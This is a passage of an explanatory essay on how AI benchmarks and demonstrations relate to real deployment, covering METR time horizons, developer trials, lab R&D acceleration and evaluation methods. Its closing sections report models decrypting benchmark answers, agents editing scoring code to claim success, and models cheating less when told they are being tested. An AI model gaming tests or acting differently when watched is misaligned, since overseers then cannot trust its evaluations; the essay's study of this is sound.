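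The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt at each patch, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thought better prompting could probably fix many of the faults, so it did not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. But METR also made the standard easier to meet by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests.

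### The length of task a model can complete

A percentage score does not show how much work the tasks involve. METR's *time horizon* is an attempt to measure this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI models on the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

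METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025.

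Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours requires about six and a half doublings, which would take nearly four years at the slower pace and just over two at the faster one.

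People often misread the measure, which is based on how long a task takes a person. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it is not how long an agent can work unattended. A task that takes a person eight hours counts as eight hours long even if an agent finishes it in ten minutes.

The other common mistake is to forget that a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes a wide gap between the 50% horizon and the 80% one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. It therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. With a 16-hour horizon, that means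 tasks of about five hours for 80% success and about 14 minutes for 99%. Real agents may not fail so evenly, but the calculation shows why an agent can have a long horizon and still face Karpathy's "march of nines".

All the original tasks also had answers that a computer could score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models kept improving exponentially at some things but were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended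 tasks.

This supports the sceptics' claim that progress is fastest where scoring is easiest. The support is limited because METR's staff judge work in their own speciality strictly and might reject many proposals from people too. Meanwhile, the pace of progress on tasks that computers can score has surprised even people who study it. A METR researcher made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and wrote the next month, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

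### Timing developers with and without AI

A model that can complete a task alone does not necessarily save time for someone who is good at the task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

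The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. At those rates, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 48 minutes.

The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and it applies to developers who already knew their programs well. Someone who has worked on a program for five years can often see at once what to change, so an assistant helps them less than it would help a newcomer. The result still showed how badly a benchmark could mislead, because the best agents of the time could resolve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

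METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
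| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero change, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than estimated. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

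Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer withholds the last task from the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

Other problems were harder to correct for. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily report how long they had spent on a task. METR concluded that its data were a poor guide to the real effect and began redesigning the study.

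The developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that it helps them in practice, since people do not usually want to keep tools that get in their way. This evidence is not conclusive, because the developers in the first trial had also believed that AI was saving them time.

### Which results are out of date

Newer models have surpassed most of these results, including the 1.96% score on SWE-bench and the 110-minute horizon. Several models now have horizons above 16 hours, and METR leaves them out of its trend line.

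METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools from the first half of 2025. In February 2026 it judged that developers were probably getting more out of AI than a year earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. Sceptics are therefore mistaken to use the 2025 trial as evidence about current tools. The follow-up is also out of date as a measure of how much time AI saves.

The newest model in the maintainers' review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so maintainers may no longer reject half of the patches that pass the tests. The review's finding about the benchmark is less dated, because the tests still do not check most of what a maintainer cares about. The finding that developers misjudged how much time AI saved them is also a reason to be wary of newer surveys that rely on such judgements.

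### The Remote Labor Index

Fixing bugs in existing programs is a small part of the work people do on computers. For *Remote Labor Index*, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which they judged its work at least as good.

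The best agent managed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had the best result, 41.3% at a high effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

This rise is hard to attribute to test-taking skill alone, because the projects come from a real market and the work is judged against a professional's finished work instead of by automatic checks. People who took the 2.5% as a sign that AI was many years from doing such work were wrong about the pace.

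The index is still a laboratory demonstration, though an unusually realistic one. The researchers chose the projects and the standard, and a professional had already delivered each project, so no client had to depend on the AI's version. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and revise the work when they are unhappy with it. An agent could produce good finished work and still do the rest of the job badly. Agents would be in use if clients chose them for new projects, paid for the results and came back.

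Even so, an agent can be worth hiring even if it usually fails. Suppose a client tries the agent first, checks its work and hires a person only if the work is not good enough. If the person charges *H*, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempt and the checking together cost *c*, the client pays *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* on average. The client therefore saves money on average if *c* is less than *pH*. In October 2025, the agent was worth trying on a $1,000 project only if the attempt and the checking cost less than $25. With a success rate of 41.3%, the limit is $413.

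The calculation holds only if the client can recognise bad work and tolerate the delay when the agent fails. A company that commissions animations every week may be able to do both, but someone who hires an engineer because they know nothing about engineering may not notice a serious error. An agent that is ready for the first client may therefore be useless to the second, even though its score is the same.

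Kapoor and colleagues have tried to get closer to real use by giving an agent a single, messier real-world task. They argue that benchmarks can understate deployed capability as well as overstate it. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), their first agent built an iPhone app called Breathe Easy and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Development took 45 minutes and accounted for $25 of that cost. One app cannot establish a success rate, but an ordinary coding benchmark would have covered only the development, about 2.5% of the cost.

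### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies should be among the first places where coding ability turns into useful work, because they have the strongest models and staff who know how to use them. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI now generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that engineers review it.

Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that the lab's internal index of its models' capabilities had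 risen at a steady rate.

The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here referred to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, not to an AI that rebuilds itself without help.

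The two figures from October are consistent because one measures code and the other measures changes. For example, there might be 100 changes of 100 lines each, with AI making 12 of them alone and writing 90 lines of each of the other 88. AI would then have written 91% of the code, although people took part in 88% of the changes. Its share of the code would be even higher if people steered it in some of those 88 changes without writing any lines themselves.

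AI can also write most of the code without making research much faster, because coding is only part of the work. If writing code takes up 30 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it five times as fast, the project still takes 76 days. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take 70 days. Lee Boonstra, a software engineer at Google, described this effect in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026). Once AI had sped up the writing, reviewing and integrating the code became the team's bottleneck.

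Kavukcuoglu's statement and the report can both be true if progress would have slowed without AI. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress had not sped up.

The two accounts do not fully match, however. Decrypt reported that the lab credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for recent progress. He may have had later models in mind, or the interview may have been more promotional than the safety report. A safety report is more reassuring if AI is not speeding up its own development, and the head of a lab has reason to make progress sound fast.

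In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% boost in productivity, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The METR trial is a good reason to be cautious about that figure, because the developers who took part were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided better evidence in November 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

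METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The two companies may really differ, or they may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. At the bottom of METR's interval, progress was 30% faster than before. If AI caused just over half of that increase, it sped up progress by about 15%, which Google might not have called significant. At the top, progress was three times as fast and AI had at least doubled the earlier pace, which would be very different from what Google reported.

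## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below pairs one demonstration from each field with the first routine use that followed. The *deployment lag* is the time between a demonstration and routine use without close supervision. "Whether" is the dispute about whether the method would work outside the test, and "when" is the dispute about how soon it would do so.

| Case | Demonstration | First routine use without close supervision | Lag | Main cause of failure or delay | Right about whether | Right about when |
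|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | None at MD Anderson, which abandoned its cancer adviser | Not yet | Patient records and project management | Sceptic | Sceptic |
| Air combat | AlphaDogfight Trials, August 2020 | None | Not yet, after six years | No test against an enemy using real sensors and weapons together | Optimist on flight, open on combat | Optimist on flight, sceptic on combat |
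| War | Maven's army exercises, early 2020s | Iran, February 2026, if a brief human approval is not close supervision | Unclear | Old target records that nobody checked | Optimist on speed, unknown on accuracy | No clear forecast |
| Driving | Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Phoenix, October 2020, with remote helpers | 13 years | Rare situations | Optimist | Mostly sceptic |
| Medicine | ImageNet contest, 2012 | Not in Sweden's breast screening trial, where a radiologist saw every image | Not yet | The job is much wider than the test | Optimist on reading images, sceptic on replacing radiologists | Sceptic |
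| Weather | GraphCast, 2022 | ECMWF's AIFS, February 2025 | 2 years | Storms forecast as too weak | Optimist | Optimist |
| Software | Agents fix about half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | About 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes, October 2026 | Partly, in under 2 years | Tests omit much of what maintainers check | Optimist | Optimist on the models, sceptic on early time savings |

The optimists did better on whether than on when. Weather forecasting is the only field in which they were clearly right about both.

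The lags depend heavily on which demonstration one counts from. Brooks first saw a self-driving car in 1987, in a talk about a vehicle on a freeway near Munich, and first rode in one of Google's in 2012, on Highway 101. Waymo (2020) dates the "world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads" to October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Waymo presumably meant the first ride without a driver, since Brooks had already ridden on a public road. Counted from these events to 2020, the lag is 33, 8 or 5 years instead of 13.

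The end date is debatable too. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless rides to existing members of its public service, and planned to admit others over the following weeks. Someone who thinks "routine" implies a large service would choose a much later date. By September 2026 Waymo was giving 1.5 million driverless rides a month in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

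The games row of the table would support the optimists if it used AlphaZero instead of Watson. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in 2017, and by 2023 programmers were using sorting routines that a later system based on it had discovered.

### Five features that might predict the result

The closer a test is to the job, the better its score should predict performance in use. Weather forecasting supports this. The lag between test and use was short, and AIFS did well on hurricane tracks, which its tests measured well, but badly on intensity, which they did not measure well. Air combat fits less well, because the 2020 simulator was a poor imitation of a real fight, yet AI agents from the same programme were flying a real jet 28 months later. Engineers can evidently make a method work even when the first test was unrealistic.

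The risk of rare but serious errors should slow deployment, and driving is the best example. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with AlphaZero, which needed a few hours of practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the practice in each round.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have evidence from outside the seven fields. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason, since complicated models are harder to test for every situation. Another possible reason is that complicated models may predict people's futures little better than simple ones, so agencies would gain little by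 switching.

War is a difficult case for the idea that the risk of serious harm delays use. American forces relied on Maven in the war on Iran, even though a mistaken strike can kill a school full of children. The people who chose to deploy it were not those most likely to die from its mistakes. The risk of serious harm probably delays use most when a regulator or a court can hold the user responsible.

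When errors do little harm, a system is more likely to be released early than to perform well. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, before finding out that it behaved erratically in long conversations. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

An opponent who adapts can turn a rare weakness into a common one. After KataGo's developers trained it against the attack that had beaten it, researchers found new ways to win. But having no opponent is little guarantee that a system will work. Epic's model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, though no one was trying to fool it. What an opponent can change also matters. Many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites, whereas a Russian unit facing guided drones can put up nets or smoke.

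Fast, clear reports of errors helped weather forecasters, who can check the accuracy of every forecast within days. Hospitals using Epic's model had no routine for checking its predictions this way and did not notice how many cases it missed. Prompt reports were not enough for Waymo, which knew its cars were passing school buses illegally. The illegal passes continued after its software fix. Developers may learn of a fault quickly and still not know how to remove it.

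The lessons may also be hard to pass on. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and that privacy rules limit what it can share, so developers may have to learn the same lessons again in each hospital or company. Weather services have an advantage because they can all train on the same archive of the world's weather.

Finally, people can restrict where a system works or step in when it struggles. Waymo, for example, started its driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area and planned to use trained operators in the cars to serve a larger area. In the British chatbot trial, however, the chatbots did far better alone than when members of the public consulted them. Human involvement helps when the person can recognise a bad answer and has time to do something about it. The officers who approved the Minab strike may have had neither the ability nor the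 time.

### Success by changing the task

Most of these systems went into use after people had made the job easier. Waymo maps its cities and keeps remote staff, a radiologist still examines every Swedish mammogram, and a Ukrainian pilot picks the drone's target.

Brooks calls a taxi service with remote helpers a "watered down system". He contrasts it with the robots his own company, Robust AI, has placed in warehouses and factories. He says these robots have no remote operators and "just work", but adds that anyone nearby can grab one by its handlebar and redirect it. So his robots, like the taxis, work in a restricted setting with people who can correct them, and the main difference is that those people are in the building. Refusing to count systems that rely on human help would exclude nearly all the robots ever deployed.

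It would be more useful to know how much help a system needs. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats this as hard evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations themselves. The ratio does rule out the idea that the cars are secretly under remote control, because each agent would have to steer about 43 cars at once.

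The number of agents on duty does not show how often the cars request advice. Waymo's fleet was driving just over four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so there were about 340 miles of driving for each hour of an agent's time. If a request takes one minute and agents do nothing else, the cars could be requesting advice as often as once every six miles. They could also be requesting it only once every hundred miles, with the agents idle most of the day.

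*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes his early 2026 inquiry into how often remote staff intervene in the operation of self-driving vehicles. The seven developers he asked know the answer, but all refused to disclose it. They did reveal that Tesla's remote workers, unlike Waymo's, can drive the car themselves, at up to 10 miles per hour.

Staff numbers can also reflect politics. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly because they feared that millions of taxi drivers would lose their jobs. So a Chinese company with 14 times as many remote staff per car as Waymo did not necessarily have worse software.

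When the task has changed, whether the optimist was right depends on what they promised. Passengers in San Francisco can already ride in a taxi with nobody at the wheel, which is enough if that was the promise. If the optimist promised a large saving in labour, one remote agent for every 43 cars looks like good progress, although that ratio leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars. Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, so the cost per paid mile is higher than the cost per mile driven.

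In radiology, by contrast, the sceptics were right. The software is good, but a system that needs a radiologist to look at every image cannot fulfil Hinton's 2016 forecast, however much reading it saves.

Changing the task also takes time, which supports the sceptics on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. The large gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Someone who predicted in 1885 that electricity would transform manufacturing and bring profits by 1895 would have been right about the change but wrong about the date.

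Some restrictions turn out to be temporary. Snow was one of the gaps in Waymo's service, but in September 2026 the company began opening rides to the public in Denver (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver's winter will show whether the cars can drive in snow or the service stops when it falls.

Other restrictions last so long that the product's name changes meaning. When Brooks made his forecasts in 2018, "flying car" meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. It now usually means an electric helicopter without wheels. If one of these starts carrying passengers, people will probably say that flying cars have arrived, but those who doubted the original idea will still have been right.

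### What seven famous cases cannot show

Seven cases are far too few to separate the effects of five features. Even if each feature were either present or absent, seven cases could cover at most seven of the 32 possible combinations. The features also tend to occur together, as the favourable ones do in weather forecasting. And it is easy to find features that fit results one already knows. A fairer test would be to use the five features to predict how well new demonstrations will carry over to use, then compare the predictions with what happens.

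Forgotten demonstrations are a bigger problem. In 2019 a large American carmaker and a robot company released a film of a humanoid robot climbing out of a van and delivering a package to a front door, in an easy setting with a wide pavement and only three steps. Brooks wrote in 2026 that the field was not much closer to making even that demonstration a reality. Few people argue about the film today, so most lists of famous AI demonstrations would leave it out.

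Omissions like this can greatly change the apparent success rate. Suppose five of seven famous demonstrations led to routine use, and so did two of 20 forgotten ones. The success rate is then 26% (7 of 27) instead of 71% (5 of 7). Nobody has a full list of AI demonstrations, so nobody knows how large the correction should be.

The standard for deployment also varies across the table. Medicine is marked "not yet" because a radiologist checks every image, while weather counts as deployed even though human forecasters write the hurricane warnings. If deployment meant that no person helps or checks, driving and weather would both become "not yet" and the table would contain no completed lag. Medicine could have a completed lag under a looser rule, based on the use of Google's eye-screening software in Indian clinics.

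Averaging the two completed lags, 13 years and 2 years, would also be a mistake because it ignores the cases that are still running, which include some of the slowest. Air combat has already taken more than six years. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that a second model of uncrewed fighter fired a missile at a digital target in November. The Air Force plans to release only limited details of the exercise that both models were due to join in December, so outsiders may learn little about how well the aircraft performed.

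Progress since 2025 makes the older lags a less certain guide. In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Eighteen months later, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

Better models do less to shorten delays that arise outside the software. The Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed, and a better program would not have shortened that follow-up. Recent progress is therefore a good reason to expect short lags for software that a computer can check, but a much weaker reason to expect them for breast screening or fighter aircraft.

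## What evidence could settle a dispute

In most of the seven fields, experts argued for years without agreeing on what would count as an answer. An expert who calls a demonstration "theater" and one who calls it a breakthrough can both keep their opinions whatever happens next, because neither has said what should happen if they are right.

### Turning a quarrel into a test

A claim becomes testable once both sides agree on the task, the conditions, the acceptable error rate, the human help the system may receive and the date. Each side must also say beforehand what result would change its mind. These terms give them a *resolution criterion*, an observable event, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did something like this when they agreed on ten tasks for AI to attempt. Rodney Brooks put dates on his 2018 forecasts about driverless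 taxis, but in 2026 he was still deciding whether cars with remote helpers counted.

When Missy Cummings and Ian McCulloh disagreed about whether the AlphaDogfight Trials were "theater", neither said what result would settle the question, or by what date. The table uses hypothetical terms to turn their disagreement into two claims they could have argued about in August 2020.

| | Claim about flight | Claim about combat |
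|---|---|---|
| Task | An AI agent flies a real fighter in dogfights against a crewed F-16 | An AI agent wins at least 26 of 40 such dogfights |
| Conditions | Simulated weapons and sensor data allowed | Simulated weapons, but data only from the jet's own sensors; several expert pilots, each with a month's practice against the agent |
| Error rate | The safety pilot never has to take over in a dogfight | Draws and takeovers count as losses |
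| Human help | A safety pilot on board | A safety pilot on board |
| Date | End of 2024 | End of 2026 |
| If it happens | Cummings withdraws "theater" | Cummings accepts that the AI can match expert pilots in a close-range fight |
| If it does not | McCulloh accepts that the contest revealed little about real aircraft | McCulloh accepts that the 5–0 win depended heavily on the simulator |

The target of 26 wins would be hard to reach by luck. An agent only as good as the pilots would reach it about 4% of the time, while one with a true win rate of three quarters would reach it about 95% of the time. Forty fights are also feasible, since the X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights in 2026.

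McCulloh would have won the argument about flight, because the X-62A's dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023 met all the terms. The deadline for the claim about combat is a few weeks away, and the public has seen no count of wins. The terms therefore need to say what happens if the results aren't published. If an unpublished result counts as a failure, the sceptic can win just because the Air Force keeps secrets. It would be better for someone who has access to the results and is trusted by both sides to report only whether the agent reached 26 wins.

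Writing down the terms might also have revealed little disagreement. If both had given the same odds on each claim, they would have been arguing about how much praise the contest deserved.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest by how much it can show about ordinary use.

| Evidence | What it can show | What a sceptic can still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Selected video | The system did the task at least once | The developer may have left out any number of failures |
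| Public benchmark | Average success on fixed tasks | The developer may have tuned the system to the tasks, or the answers may be online |
| Hidden test | Success on tasks the developer has not seen | The tasks may not resemble the job, and outsiders cannot check them for mistakes |
| Test by adversaries | How the system copes with people trying to defeat it | The attackers may have had too little skill, time or access |
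| Supervised trial | Performance in the real setting | Supervisors prevent failures, and the organisers choose the conditions |
| Unsupervised use with full incident reports | How often things go wrong in ordinary use, including rare cases | The operator chooses where the system works, and people doing the same job may face different conditions |
| Randomised comparison | Whether using the system changes the outcome | The result may not hold for a new version or another place, and the trial may be too small to detect rare harm |

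A video of a robot completing a task is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a team that films 30 attempts has a 96% chance of recording at least one success.

Public benchmarks have become easier to cheat on now that models can search the web. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark during testing and decrypted the answers. A hidden test makes this harder, but bad questions are more likely to stay in it because outsiders can't point them out.

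When adversaries test a system, one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is weak evidence that there is none unless the attackers were skilled and had enough time. OpenAI Five's opponents had four days, while the researchers who beat KataGo could train against their own copy of it for as long as they liked.

Evidence from unsupervised use removes the objection that a person was preventing failures, but detecting serious failures takes a lot of use, as the mileage calculation for driverless cars shows. Reports of that use also have to be complete. Crash reports alone would not have revealed how often Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, and the developers Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars received remote help.

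A randomised comparison comes last because it tests what matters most to a buyer or a patient, whether things go better with the system than without it. For a rare disaster, the last two rows should be swapped. A clinical trial with 10,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 100,000, while reports from ten million uses would contain about 100 cases.

### What benchmark scores predict

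Most arguments about language models still rest on benchmark scores, so it matters whether those scores predict anything else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, then used it to predict the models' time horizons as measured by METR. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in time horizons. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model. Some of these comparisons involved only about ten models, so the individual figures are unreliable, but a forecaster should still prefer a combination of benchmarks to any single score.

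The time horizon is itself a laboratory measure, though. Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work and are meant to be closer to actual use. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests do not. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and the main analysis used 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks studied.

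Zhu applied two tests, with opposite results. In the *structural* test, Zhu looked for a separate *factor*, a hidden ability that would make scores on the economic benchmarks rise and fall together. After adjusting for each model's release date, Zhu found only one factor, which all 12 benchmarks shared, so by this standard the economic benchmarks don't measure anything distinct.

For the *predictive* test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation. Three factors, which allow a model to be good at some things and worse at others, explained 81%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero, so a single average leaves out some information that helps predict the scores.

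The structural and predictive tests give different results partly because they have different thresholds. The structural test detects a new factor only if it accounts for a lot of shared variation, and 96 configurations is a small sample for detecting one. The predictive test requires only a slight improvement in predictions. Its result is weak evidence that the economic benchmarks are special, because using three factors improved predictions of most of the other benchmarks too, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

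For a company choosing a model, the result means that a high rank on a "work" benchmark mostly reflects how well the model does on benchmarks in general. About half of the variation in the main factor is associated with release date, so comparing models released in the same month is more informative than comparing this year's models with last year's. Neither test used any data on how the models performed at work.

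Zhu also showed how to apply a resolution criterion strictly. In a plan fixed before the analysis, Zhu predicted that adjusting for release date would reduce the main factor's share of the shared variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu recorded the prediction as failed.

People who agree on a test also have to specify more than the ability they want to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of safety qualities such as bias or refusing harmful requests often did not, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning had the reverse problem, with rankings that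 matched across the two groups about as closely as they matched within each group.

In a comparison of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or free answers marked by another AI) was about twice as strongly associated with similar rankings as sharing a subject. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks need not mean that they are bad, since "bias" covers many different faults. But if two people bet on whether a model is "unbiased", each could cite a respectable benchmark as evidence that they had won.

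### Reading what the agent did

A score also doesn't show how an agent got its result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent received, did and produced. They cite agents that found a benchmark's answers online and others that changed the scoring code to report success.

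Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer while following the airline's policy. They studied 13 models and scored each on the share of tasks it would complete five times out of five. Using the logs, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

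Some of that rise was inevitable, because the team found suspicious tasks partly by looking for ones that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. But they also checked each task by hand, and an answer key that breaks the airline's own rules is wrong no matter how many agents fail the task.

Reading the logs also revealed a weakness that the scores did not show. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy when a customer persisted, for example by giving an improper refund. This comparison used only 13 tasks, and both models are old. Still, the difference would matter a great deal to an airline, since customers would soon learn to keep asking.

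An optimist can reply that a success counts however the agent achieved it. That is reasonable if the same shortcut will be available at work, but an agent that copies the answer from a benchmark's website has used one that won't be. Kirgis and colleagues accept that reading long logs is expensive and that the AI systems that do much of the reading make mistakes, so they recommend that people check a sample of those systems' judgements.

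### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a weather model, a language model may detect that a request looks artificial and respond differently. This affects every row of the evidence table in which a developer or evaluator sets the tasks.

Models are fairly good at noticing when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of each company's models, the newest did best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in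 a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% in how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. At least one newer model reacts much more strongly. In November 2026 a researcher writing as peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls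 it very tentative. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

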